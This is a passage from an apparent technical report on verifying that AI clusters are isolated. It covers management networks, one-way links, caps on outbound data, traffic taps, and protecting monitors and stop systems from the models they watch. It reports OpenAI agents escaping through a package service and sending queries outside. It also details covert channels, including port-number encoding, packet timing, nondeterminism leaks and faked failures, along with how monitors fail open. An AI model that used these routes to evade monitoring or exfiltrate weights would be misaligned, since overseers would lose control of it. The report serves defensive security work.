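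An inspector who tests only the main network can miss a connection from the management network to the office network or a supplier's support center. That connection may remain even if the firewall blocks everything, no server can load a web page, and staff unplug the main uplink. The firewall's logs don't show the connection because its traffic bypasses the firewall, and a scan of the main network doesn't find it because the management controllers have addresses on a different network.

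The two networks also meet inside every server. The controller can alter the operating system, and on many server models, software running in the operating system can contact the controller through an internal link. An intruder, or an AI model that has escaped its sandbox, might go from the server into its controller, across the management network to another server's controller, and into that server. If the second server runs the monitor, it has then crossed the inner boundary without using the main network.

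Some servers let the management controller share the main network port, which leaves no separate cable for an inspector to find. Some models can also switch to the shared port automatically when the dedicated one has no cable, so unplugging the management cable to isolate the controller may instead connect the controller to the main network.

The management network needs its own complete inspection. Inspectors should confirm that each server's management controller uses only its dedicated port. They should check that the management switches let controllers exchange messages with the administrators' machines but not with each other. They should also follow every uplink to its end. The number of controllers on the network should equal the number of servers in the building, because a missing controller may be connected somewhere else. The servers that run the monitors and those that run the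 models should have their controllers on separate management switches, with separate administrator accounts, so that one stolen password does not give an intruder access to both.

The controllers supply much of this evidence, and a compromised controller can report false settings. Inspectors can test a sample independently by watching which switch port shows activity when an administrator sends a command.

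### Power and cooling controls

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) searched an infrastructure operator's networks at the operator's invitation. Using a standard user account on an ordinary office computer, its analysts could connect to a machine on the industrial control system's network. The computers meant to be guarded entry points to the industrial controls and the heating and cooling controls lacked the extra protection and monitoring that such computers need. The analysts found no sign of an intruder, but they reported that the operator kept too few logs for a thorough search, so this is only weak evidence that there was none.

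A data center's cooling and power controls are similar equipment, and several contractors often install and maintain them. Inspectors should trace them like any other system, starting with suppliers' remote maintenance links. Liquid cooling ties these controls more closely to the servers, because a leak sensor in a rack may have to close a valve or cut the power quickly. Such a connection is reasonable and belongs on the permitted list with the exact signals it may carry, but whoever controls it can shut down a monitor by reporting a false leak.

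### Disconnecting links and watching what stops

Inspectors can also look for undeclared connections by having staff cut the declared ones and seeing what still works. Staff unplug the links that cross the boundary one at a time, while inspectors record which services fail on each side. If a service fails unexpectedly, it had an undocumented dependence on that link. Staff then unplug all the links at once, and inspectors try to get a message out by every method they can think of, including name lookups, time synchronization, email and the management network. If any message arrives, there is an undeclared path.

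A network port normally shows a live link only when powered equipment is at the other end. If staff shut down everything inside the boundary, the outside ports that connect to it should go dark. Any port that goes dark but isn't on the list has an undeclared cable. This resembles the nuclear plant test in which staff power one group of equipment while the others stay disconnected. The port check needs a complete shutdown, so the practical times for it are before the cluster opens and during major electrical maintenance.

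These tests can miss connections for several reasons. If a link has a backup, nothing stops when staff unplug it. Computers store recent answers, so a service that depends on an outside server may keep running normally for hours. OpenAI's inference engines store permissions for up to 35 seconds, and stored name lookups can last a day, so the links have to stay unplugged for more than a day. A cellular modem that connects once a month probably won't transmit during the test, and neither will an adversary who knows the test date.

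### Sealing, recording changes and reinspecting

Once an area passes, inspectors can put numbered, tamper-evident seals on it and photograph them. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the sealed equipment since the inspection. Seals work best on equipment that staff rarely need to touch, such as boundary patch panels, unused fibers and blocked ports. On compute racks, where parts fail daily, technicians would break seals so often that a broken one would not be evidence of tampering. A skilled adversary may also copy or reattach a seal, so inspectors should keep their own photographs.

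Each repair should have a record of who opened the rack, what they replaced and which ports they used, with port maps from before and after. If the maps differ in a way the repair doesn't explain, someone should investigate that day. For air-gapped cranes, the Coast Guard recommends choosing a single port and cable for any temporary connection. Policy should specify who may use it and when, security staff should know about each use, and afterward someone should disconnect the cable and confirm that the crane is isolated again. An AI cluster could apply the same rule to suppliers' diagnostic laptops.

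The record covers only work that people report. Comparing port maps every hour catches unreported changes on the switches, and unannounced visits catch some of the changes made elsewhere.

### What attestation adds

Attestation can replace some of this labor. The verifier sends a chip a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old response. The chip combines the number with measurements of its firmware and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the hardware. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the measurements with approved versions.

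A valid answer shows that a genuine chip of a certain type responded just now and reported certain firmware. Aarne (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that processors, accelerators and network chips can already do this. Confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area of the chip, also lets outsiders check which code is running there. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the purpose of these areas as proving that software runs unaltered on hardware that another party operates. Such checks are valuable for a cluster's management network because it is hard to tell by looking at a controller whether its firmware has been altered.

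Attestation doesn't reveal how machines are cabled, so a chip would return the same response if someone plugged a modem into the next server. It also can't show that an inventory is complete, because the verifier can't challenge a device it doesn't know about. Without further steps, such as timing the response, the verifier can't rule out that the chip is in another building.

Better hardware may narrow this gap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses mechanisms that could verifiably report a training cluster's configuration or location. If every accelerator and switch signed a list of its neighbors, the verifier could build a hard-to-fake map of the links between them. The map would still miss a splitter on one of the fibers and any device outside the scheme.

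Aarne proposes extending attestation to a whole data center and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties could check. He says this needs more research and precise standards. The combination is sensible because the cameras would show people connecting cables, which the chips can't detect.

### How much to check

A large cluster may have 100,000 cables, and inspectors would prefer to check a sample. If a share *p* of the cables is wrong and an inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong cable is

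1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 299, this comes to 95%. An inspector who checks 299 cables and finds no fault can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cables are wrong. In a cluster of 100,000 cables, that could still leave several hundred wrong ones. This is a good result for workmanship but poor evidence of isolation, because a single hidden link is enough to break the claim. The same 299 checks have about a 0.3% chance (299/100,000) of finding one particular cable.

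| Wrong cables among 100,000 | Chance that 299 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

The last column assumes that the inspector never checks the same cable twice, which matters for large samples. At ten minutes per cable, 95,000 checks would take one person almost eight years, or a team of 50 about two months, and technicians would be changing the cluster throughout.

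The formula also assumes that a check always recognizes a wrong cable. If inspectors notice only 80% of wrong cables, they need 373 clean checks instead of 299. No number of checks will find a device hidden so well that inspectors would never notice it. Inspectors should draw the sample from the physical ports in the racks, because a sample drawn from the cable schedule cannot include unlisted cables.

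Naci argues in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* that random sampling works well against an adversary who wants to stay undetected, because it has to catch only one instance of cheating, though a commenter was skeptical. The argument is strong for cheating that someone must repeat, such as sending disguised data thousands of times. But a hidden cable is a single object that stays in place, so repeated sampling is slow to find it. Checking a new random sample of 299 cables every month for a year would have about a 3.5% chance of finding it.

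Inspectors therefore need to decide, check by check, what one missed fault would cost.

| What to check | How much of it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything that passes through the outer boundary | All, by hand | One missed link defeats the claim |
| Cables between the models' machines and the monitors or stop systems | All, by hand | The same applies to the inner boundary |
| Devices connected to more than one zone, and management switches with their uplinks | All, by hand | They can bridge the boundary without a new cable |
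| Controller settings and firmware | All, by software, with a random sample by hand | There are thousands, and the sample tests whether the software reports are accurate |
| Spare ports, modems and radios | All on boundary and management equipment; elsewhere, one machine of each model plus a random sample | Identical machines should have identical parts, unless someone has altered one |
| Cables that start and end among the models' own machines | All port maps by software, with a random sample by hand | A mistake here usually affects performance, not isolation |
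| Labels, repair records and workmanship | Random sample | The aim is to estimate an error rate |

A complete check by hand is practical only if few cables cross the boundaries, which is one reason to design clusters with one or two crossing points and to put monitors in their own racks with their own switches.

### What carries over from nuclear plants

Many of the nuclear methods transfer with little change. Rules that two people can check with the same result are as useful in a server hall as in a reactor building, and so are inspections done before the builders cover the work. Under the NRC's instrumentation procedure, records should document how engineers justified every departure from the design. In a cluster, this would mean a written reason for each temporary cable. A vertical slice also works well, with an inspector following one stop order from the design documents through the software,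 the switch settings and the cables to the controller that cuts the power.

The most useful idea to borrow may be the "associated circuit", a label that an ordinary circuit keeps even when an analysis shows it to be harmless. An AI company could put a similar label on any service that both the models and the outside world can reach, such as package servers, name lookup, metrics and login services. Inspectors would then keep these services on their list permanently, however well configured they were.

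The separation distances mostly don't apply here, because a three-foot gap stops a fire from spreading but doesn't stop data. The exemption for fiber also has to be removed.

The speed of change is a harder problem. A nuclear plant does much of its wiring work during refueling, and engineers approve each change in advance. If technicians in a cluster reconnected 50 cables a day and put one in a thousand into the wrong port, the cluster would gain a wrong connection about every 20 days. Most of these would be harmless or would stop something from working, but a yearly walkdown would find many of them months late. Requiring advance approval for every replaced cable would halt the cluster, so strict approval makes sense only at the boundaries. Inside them, automatic comparison after each repair has to catch most wrong connections.

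Nuclear inspectors choose what to sample partly by its importance to safety, which makes sense when faults are accidents. An intelligent adversary would predict this and use something unimportant, such as the network port of a humidity sensor. The inspector, not the owner, should therefore pick the sample at random on the day of the inspection.

Unlike a dishonest owner, a model inside the cluster can't plug in a cable without persuading a person to do it. Inspectors who are guarding only against the model can therefore treat an unplugged cable as disconnected, but they should count a port as open if a command can enable it.

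## Links that must stay open: one-way devices, rate limits and recorded traffic

A careful inspection of a working AI cluster ends with a short list of cables that cross the boundary and must stay connected to send out logs, bring in software and return replies to customers. Engineers can build each of these links so that data passes in only one direction, cap the amount of data it carries, or record everything that passes so that someone can check it later. These methods don't help with any cable the inspectors missed.

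### One-way links

An ordinary fiber-optic connection has a transceiver at each end, with a laser for sending and a light detector for receiving. In a one-way link, or data diode, one end has only a laser and the other has only a detector. An intruder who takes over the receiving end can't send anything back because that end has no light source. A firewall is weaker because it depends on its rules being set correctly. According to *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a badly configured firewall can let all traffic into a network.

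*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) suggests adding an optical isolator, a part that normally keeps reflected light out of a laser but can also serve as a data diode. An isolator blocks only certain wavelengths, so the sending device should still have no detector and the receiving device no laser. The owner can also watch for signals going the wrong way by attaching optical splitters on both sides of the isolator, which copy part of the light in the fiber.

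#### What the US nuclear rules require

The main US regulation on nuclear cybersecurity, section 73.54 of Title 10, requires "high assurance" that the computers behind a plant's safety, security and emergency functions are adequately protected. It does not mention one-way links, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it as performance-based, which leaves the method to the owner. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes a method the agency accepts. In the guide's model architecture, the owner sorts digital systems into security levels, and data can flow out of the levels that hold safety and security systems but not back into them.

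The current version of the guide, the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), is voluntary, like the guide on separating cables. Plants licensed under a newer, alternative regulation need only "reasonable assurance", presumably a lower standard. The draft guide to that regulation, the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), is also voluntary. An inspector therefore can't assume that a plant has one-way links, and has to read its cybersecurity plan to find out what the owner promised.

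EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, recommends sending readings from a plant's operating equipment to its monitoring and diagnostic systems through one-way devices or analog interfaces, such as a wire whose voltage represents a temperature. Those systems can then use the plant's own sensors but cannot send the plant commands.

#### Choosing the direction

A nuclear plant can use one-way links that only send data out, because the main risk is an incoming command and most of its readings are not secret. An AI developer has to guard against both incoming commands and leaks of secret data, and a one-way link blocks only one of these.

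| Direction of the link | What it prevents | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outward only | Outsiders sending commands in; a model inside receiving replies | Model weights or other secrets leaving; harmful data reaching the system that receives the logs |
| Inward only | Anything leaving | Malicious software or poisoned training data entering |

Send-only links would have prevented much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. In principle, the metrics and logging connections that the company kept could run over such links. A model that took control of one could still send data out, but it could not browse the web, log in to another company's server or read a chatbot's answer, because all of these need a reply. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have been impossible over such a link. Authentication also needs a reply, so the login service would have to move inside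 the boundary.

Inward links suit software packages and the stored web pages that OpenAI uses for training. Staff outside the boundary would choose the files and push copies in, so no machine inside would need to fetch anything. Artifactory, the package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped, could have kept its internet connection on the outer side of a one-way device and sent packages in through that device. Isode, a company that writes messaging software, says a diode is only part of a safe design for bringing data into a protected network. The files also need a staging area where staff can check them for malware before they go any further.

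#### What is lost without a return path

Most network software expects an acknowledgment after each batch of data and will stop or retry without one. Engineers therefore put a computer on each side of a one-way link. The sending computer accepts files normally, acknowledges them itself, and transmits them across the link in a form that needs no reply. It can't learn whether they arrived, so it has to send extra data that lets the receiver repair errors, and number the files so that the receiver notices a missing one. It should also send a regular signal when there are no files to transfer, so that staff watching the logs can tell a broken link from a lack of traffic.

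Engineers cannot repair or update the equipment inside through an outward-only link, so updates arrive on a USB drive or an engineer's laptop. Supporters of integrated shutdown systems consider this one of the main weaknesses of air gaps. An engineer may also be tempted to add a slow return line for acknowledgments. That makes the connection two-way, and the inspector should treat it as such, however little data the line carries.

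#### Testing a one-way link

An inspector can open both ends of a one-way optical link and confirm that the sender has no detector and the receiver has no laser. While the link is out of service, the inspector can also shine light into the receiving end at several wavelengths and measure whether any comes out at the sending end. Cankaya proposes making the optical parts easy to swap, so that either side can remove one without warning and send it to a laboratory.

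The connections around a data diode are more likely to break the isolation than the diode itself. The computers on either side each have a baseboard management controller, and if both controllers are on the same management network, data can bypass the diode. Two one-way links in opposite directions between the same two systems also form a two-way connection, although each link would pass its own test. The NRC's guidance calls for walkdowns that include physical and electronic checks of critical equipment and whatever is connected to it, which should catch both faults.

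### A cap on outbound data

An outward link that carries logs can also carry a stolen model, given enough time. The SL5 draft is meant to make such a theft very slow. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive models inside "weight enclaves", isolated subnetworks that contain only the model files and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training, running and studying the internal workings of the models. Accelerators in an enclave would run only code that the organization has tested and signed. Any experiments that AI models conduct would run outside the enclave, in the larger secured network.

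Each enclave must fit within one building or site, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, although code goes in and model outputs come out through controlled interfaces. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. This limit is meant to hold even if an intruder has defeated every other defense undetected.

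The time needed to copy a model out is

*t* = 8*S*/*B*

where *S* is the size of the model in bytes, *B* is the speed of the link in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For a 2-terabyte model (2 × 10¹² bytes), the times are as follows.

| Speed of the link | Time to send 2 terabytes |
| --- | --- |
| 100 Gbit/s, a typical link at a data center's edge | 160 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |
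| 10 kbit/s | 51 years |

At 1 Mbit/s, a thief would need about six months of undetected access, and by then the developer may well have a better model. At 10 kbit/s, theft over the link is pointless.

A thief can shorten these times by storing each of the model's numbers with a quarter of the bits, which reduces 185 days to 46 but usually makes the model somewhat worse. The cap also has to cover all outgoing links together, because ten links carrying 1 Mbit/s each would reduce the 185 days to 18.5.

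Rate limits are a good defense against the theft of model weights, which are large, but they do almost nothing to stop a model from sending a short message or a thief from stealing an idea. A 1-megabyte file describing how a company trains its models would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in 8 seconds. The question about the capital of France that an OpenAI agent sent out in September would cross even a 10 kbit/s link in well under a second.

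#### Why serving weakens the cap

The link has to be fast enough for the model's legitimate output. If a company serves a million tokens a second at four bytes each, the link must carry 4 megabytes (32 megabits) per second, and any lower cap would delay customers. At that speed, 2 terabytes can leave in about six days. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity to avoid attention would still finish in about 19 months.

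Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true. They also suggest ways to shrink the output. The enclave can strip out a model's reasoning before sending its answer, combine many results into one, or send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. Systems that need large volumes of data can move inside the enclave.

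The draft leaves service to ordinary customers out of the secured network, which avoids the worst of the problem. A company that wants to sell access to its most capable model can't avoid it, because the same weights would be on systems designed to produce a lot of output.

The cap also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible, and suggest a speculative alternative: reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronize once a day using drives. These drives give data a second way out of a site. A 2-terabyte model fits on a single pocket-sized drive, so an inspector has to account for every drive that enters or leaves as strictly as for every cable.

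#### Testing the cap

The draft does not yet give a figure for the cap and lists it as an open question. Once an organization has chosen a figure, an inspector can test the cap by sending as much data as possible through every outgoing link at once and measuring what arrives outside. The test should last for hours, since a device may allow short bursts above its limit.

The inspector also needs to know what enforces the rate limit. A speed setting on a fast switch is only a logical control, which anyone with the administrator's password can change. A transmitter that is physically unable to signal faster than 1 Mbit/s is much better evidence. If the limiting device breaks, the link should stop carrying traffic, and the inspector can check this by switching the device off.

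### Fixed pods of chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar limit, but its purpose is to stop someone from combining many small groups of chips into one large training cluster. In this proposal, which Kulp and others put forward in 2024 as the "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod whose chips communicate with each other at full speed but have only a very slow connection to anything outside. A security component in the hardware lets each chip connect only to the others in its pod, and the chips should stop working if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip.

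This would interfere with training. Pods that train copies of the same model must regularly combine their corrections to it, called gradients, which are normally about as large as the model itself. By the formula above, each exchange for a 2-terabyte model would take 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 185 days at 1 Mbit/s.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a more flexible version, in which each chip has a cap on how many others it can connect to, and only a trusted body such as a regulator could change the cap. This would suit owners whose needs change, but an attacker who could forge the regulator's instruction could raise the cap.

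O'Gara and colleagues themselves identify weaknesses in both versions. The owner of several pods could tamper with a few chips and use them as a bridge, passing only the combined gradients between pods. Data might also leave through the slower connection between an accelerator and its server's main processor, which might still be fast enough. Methods for training over slow links are improving, so a cap that is low enough today may not be in a few years. It is also an open question how to replace a broken chip in a pod that is supposed to reject unfamiliar chips.

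Pods are growing too. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that Google's pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators and expects a planned NVIDIA system, with 576 chips in a single rack, to be able to train a model as capable as the best of early 2026. A slow outside link would not hinder a training run that stays within one pod.

Pods help verify isolation mainly by reducing the inspector's work. An inspector could connect a spare chip to check that the pod rejects it, measure the speed of the outside link, and then spend the remaining time on the few cables that leave the pod. There is not yet an established way to confirm remotely that a pod is intact, so someone has to visit.

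### Recording what passes

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, which can reveal what data left, whereas a rate limit only restricts how much. A passive tap is an optical splitter, which needs no power or software. An active tap receives the data and sends it on again, so it can also alter what passes. Deutsche Börse, which operates the German stock exchange, used 60 such devices in its Frankfurt data center to capture and timestamp traffic, in a business where some traders have reasons to hide what they do.

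Taps are harder to use between rivals because the cluster's owner won't let an outsider read its traffic, and the outsider won't trust the owner's recording. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device to solve this problem, intended for international agreements in which one state checks that another is not secretly running AI workloads.

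#### Following one reply through the device

The device sits just inside the data center, between the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic and the network that distributes it to the servers, so a model's replies reach it in readable form. If the owner also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device records the encrypted version and the owner has to keep the keys.

The device first cleans the reply's headers, the addressing information that network software attaches to each packet of data. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a sender can hide messages in them. For example, an outside client can send one secret bit per connection by connecting from port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. A part called the active warden replaces these fields with random values and keeps a table so it can restore the original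 port numbers when an answer comes back.

Anyone who chose the random values alone could use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result if the other's number is truly random. Fixed values would be a simpler solution, but they would make connections easier to hijack.

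The device then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since a sender could also encode a message in the gaps between packets.

Next, a processor computes a hash of the reply's contents. A hash is a short number calculated from data so that any change to the data changes the number, and nobody can recover the data from the number. The verifier receives only the hashes, over a separate fiber, while the owner stores the full contents.

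Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the owner for the matching records. The owner enters these into a closed facility that both sides monitor, rather than handing them to the verifier. Computers there check that the records produce the same hashes, then rerun the model on the recorded prompts to see whether it gives the recorded answers. By the same arithmetic as for sampling cables, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an owner who has misreported 0.1% of the records.

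#### No processor that both sides must trust

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed the device this way because a rival state could tamper with a chip in ways that inspection can't reliably detect. One known method changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon, leaving the circuit layout untouched. Cankaya adds that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

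In the gateway, each side instead relies on its own processors and watches the other side's processors through optical splitters. A fused splitter is two glass fibers melted together, so either side can check under a microscope that it contains no electronics.

| Part of the device | The risk | How the other side checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers for the headers | One side chooses them to carry a message | Both contribute, and both compare the cleaned headers with the agreed values |
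| Hash processor, which the verifier trusts | It sends the owner's secrets to the verifier | A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent, and the owner recalculates the hashes |
| Timing control on the hash line, which the owner trusts | It alters or drops hashes | A splitter gives the verifier's processor a copy of the output to compare with what it sent |

The hashes could still reveal the tokens if the device hashed each one separately. A model chooses from perhaps 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash them all in advance and match each hash to its token. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or using one hash to cover many messages, for example 100.

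#### Cost and storage

One estimate of the storage needed for recorded traffic assumes 100,000 accelerators of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with a separate message of about 200 bytes for every token. The owner would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. The verifier would store about 200 petabytes, with one hash per message. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, and grouping tokens and compressing the data could reduce them by several orders of magnitude. Even the pessimistic storage cost is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

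Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. Cankaya estimates that materials for taps at the boundary of a 200,000-accelerator site would cost about $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of the site, assuming 100 times as much traffic as the model's replies alone would generate. The estimate excludes the physical security needed to stop people from running a cable around the taps, which may well cost more.

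#### What gets past the device

Nobody has built the complete device. A simulation in ordinary software handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a single link at a data center's edge typically runs at 100 Gbit/s, about 2,500 times faster. Other researchers have built active wardens from network switches that handle 100 Gbit/s, which makes this gap less of a concern. But those wardens are designed for one party that owns and trusts the device, so the arrangement between two rivals remains untested.

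The largest remaining leak is the model's own output. Rerunning a model does not always give the same answer, because accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on how the work is arranged. So checkers have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest owner can hide data in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, based on tests of one openly available model. For 200,000 accelerators at full output, that comes to about 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

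A smaller service leaks much less. At a million tokens a second, a leak of 0.1 bits per token is 100 kbit/s, and stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about five years. Without the checks, a token could carry up to about 17 bits, and the same theft could take as little as about 11 days. Checking recorded traffic slows the theft by a factor of more than 150, but the time it takes still depends on how many tokens the company serves. The leak would shrink further if developers made their models' calculations exactly repeatable, which DeepSeek has reportedly done for a large production model with little loss of speed.

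A dishonest owner could also fake a hardware failure and encode a message in the point where a reply breaks off. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The design does not limit incoming hidden messages, because customers can write anything in a prompt.

Short messages are harder to stop, as they are with rate limits. The device cannot stop an owner from running a secret computation inside the building. It is meant to keep the results from leaving, but a single faked failure is enough to send out a yes or a no. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues accept that trying to block every bit is probably futile, and they leave detecting secret computation to other methods.

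The design also depends on the device being the only way out. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume that someone is physically monitoring the site to rule out other exits, such as a hidden cable or radio transmitter, and do not try to solve that problem. The device therefore supplements physical inspection. If a contractor's forgotten fiber leaves through another wall, the isolation claim can be false even when the gateway's records are perfect.

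#### When the owner is honest but the model may not be

An AI company that mainly fears its own models doesn't need a gateway this complicated. It trusts its own recording equipment, so it can keep the full traffic without hashes or splitters and search all of it instead of a random sample, which matters for rare events. In a log of a billion records, 3,200 random checks would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of picking any of the 20 chatbot queries that OpenAI's agent sent in September, while a search for unfamiliar destinations would probably find all of them.

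However, recording does not stop anything, and the automatic stop is what failed in September. A complete record that the agents couldn't alter would have been more useful in July, when OpenAI took weeks to work out what its agents had been doing. Copying traffic with a passive splitter on the cable is safer than logging it on a server, because an intruder who controls the server can delete the log but has no access to the splitter.

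An inspector can test a tap by sending a known file through the link and checking that the right record, or its hash, appears. For an active device, the inspector can also send packets with odd port numbers or padding and confirm that the device changes them. Cutting the power to an active tap should stop all traffic, so anything that still gets through is taking another route.

### Taps at the boundary and taps inside

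Taps at a data center's edge can capture everything that enters or leaves with few devices, provided the site has no other exits. Traffic between machines inside can stay within a room or a rack, so a verifier needs taps in many more places to see it. Cankaya compares the options for a site that trains and serves models.

| Where the taps are | What they capture | Share of the site's cost | Main difficulty |
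| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer boundary | Prompts, replies and administrators' sessions | Less than 0.01% | Messages hidden in legitimate traffic |
| Storage network | Training data, and models being loaded or saved | Roughly 0.3% to 0.75% | Sudden bursts of traffic |
| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples of the calculations in progress | About 0.2% to 1.5% | Too much data to record in full, and weak light signals |
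| Copper links inside a rack | Nothing, with current equipment | Unknown | Needs the cooperation of chip makers |

Most of the difference in cost comes from traffic volume. A unit of 256 accelerators sends less than 1 Gbit/s of model output externally, while the links that connect it to other units for training can carry about 200,000 Gbit/s. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every one of these links and having an optical switch choose one at random to record. The owner would not know which link the switch had chosen, and even a small fragment of a calculation is distinctive enough to compare with what the owner declared.

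An active tap at the boundary can delay data by a few milliseconds without customers noticing, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. Between accelerators, even a tiny delay slows training, so only passive splitters are practical there.

Splitters take some of the light that the receiver needs. Many short links inside data centers use a type of fiber with little light to spare, and even a splitter that takes just 5% of the light works on them only if they have no patch panels. Longer links usually have more margin, but measurements across Meta's data centers show that some working links are already close to failure. Cankaya therefore expects splitters to cause a measurable increase in link failures, and a brief interruption on one link can disrupt a large training run.

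Copper links are the main gap in recording traffic. Engineers can't split an electrical signal passively the way they can split light, so a tap on copper has to read the signal and send it on, which adds delay and needs parts that manufacturers don't currently offer. Cankaya estimates that it would take at least a year before anyone could start making such taps. Designers are also moving more computation into copper-connected racks, so taps inside the data center will probably capture a smaller share of it over time.

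Verification that nothing inside a cluster can reach the outside should start with taps at the boundary, which are cheap and use existing technology. Taps on the links between accelerators are meant to reveal secret workloads, and they add little evidence about isolation.

Verifying that a model can't reach its monitors or controls requires taps in places that these proposals mostly ignore. Cankaya's overview of tap points omits the separate management network for simplicity, but an intruder can use that network to control every server. Its links are slow compared with the training network's, and only a few connect the management switches to the administrators' machines. A company could afford to record all the traffic on those few links, and any command that no administrator remembers sending would stand out.

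## Keeping monitors and shutdown systems out of the models' reach

Inside the data center, a monitor has to receive data from the machines that run a model, and a shutdown system has to be able to send those machines a stop order. The model must not be able to use either connection to interfere with the monitor or the shutdown system. The two connections need different protection because monitoring data flows away from the model and stop orders flow toward it.

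### Observation out

How much data has to leave depends on what the monitor reads. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers backed by human responders. The lowest layer is activation probes, detectors that read the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sets the probes to accept some false alarms and also sends for review a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. In the next layer, a second AI model reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. Frontier training runs go straight to this second model, which checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space.

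Probes, which read a model's internal activations, need much more bandwidth than reviewers that read only its text. If a model represents each token with 10,000 two-byte numbers, every layer produces 20,000 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. Probes therefore have to run beside the model. A text-only reviewer can run in separate racks, because even 100,000 agents writing 100 tokens a second each would produce only about 320 Mbit/s.

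If the text a monitor reads reaches it over a one-way link, the hardware prevents the model from logging in to the monitor, reading its settings or checking whether it has flagged anything.

Hardware can't guarantee that the data a monitor receives is true or harmless. The monitor has to process whatever the model wrote, so the machine that receives the model's output should have no powers beyond raising an alarm. False readings are easier to prevent if the monitor's copy comes from a passive splitter on the cable that carries the output. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Write-once storage protects records after they are stored but doesn't correct entries that were false when they arrived.

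Because the passive splitter needs no power, the model's traffic keeps flowing if the monitor crashes, possibly without anyone noticing. Engineers call this failing open. To make the system fail closed instead, the monitor should send a regular signal to the stop system, which halts the model if the signal stops. The signal shows only that the monitor is switched on, so staff should also insert harmless test events at random times and check that the monitor reports them.

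### Commands in

A stop system can either halt the model when it receives a stop order or let the model run only while it keeps receiving permission. Cutting the cable that carries the signal leaves the model running in the first design and halts it in the second.

An inward one-way link lets the console send orders while giving the model's machines no path to the console. The console then receives no signal showing whether the model stopped, so staff need to confirm it through the observation link. Two opposite one-way links between the same two systems amount to an ordinary connection, so the links should end at different machines, with the monitor receiving and the console sending. The monitor needs to send the console only one kind of message, a request to halt a particular job. An intruder in the monitor could then cause needless halts or suppress real alarms, but could not allow anything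 to run.

The control service could also grant permission over a one-way link by broadcasting a signed, numbered list of permitted jobs every ten seconds. The machines would halt any job missing from the latest list, or all jobs if no new list arrived. The system would fail closed without the model's machines sending any message to the controls. The signature would prevent forged lists, and the number would prevent replays of old ones.

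### Control Room

OpenAI's stop service, Control Room, is permission-based, but it needs two-way communication because the inference engine must check a job's ID with the service before producing output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research workload that draws output from a model. Each ID links the job to an approved safety case.

One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A refusal therefore applies to the job on every engine it uses and leaves other jobs on those engines running, whereas cutting power to a server would stop every job on it.

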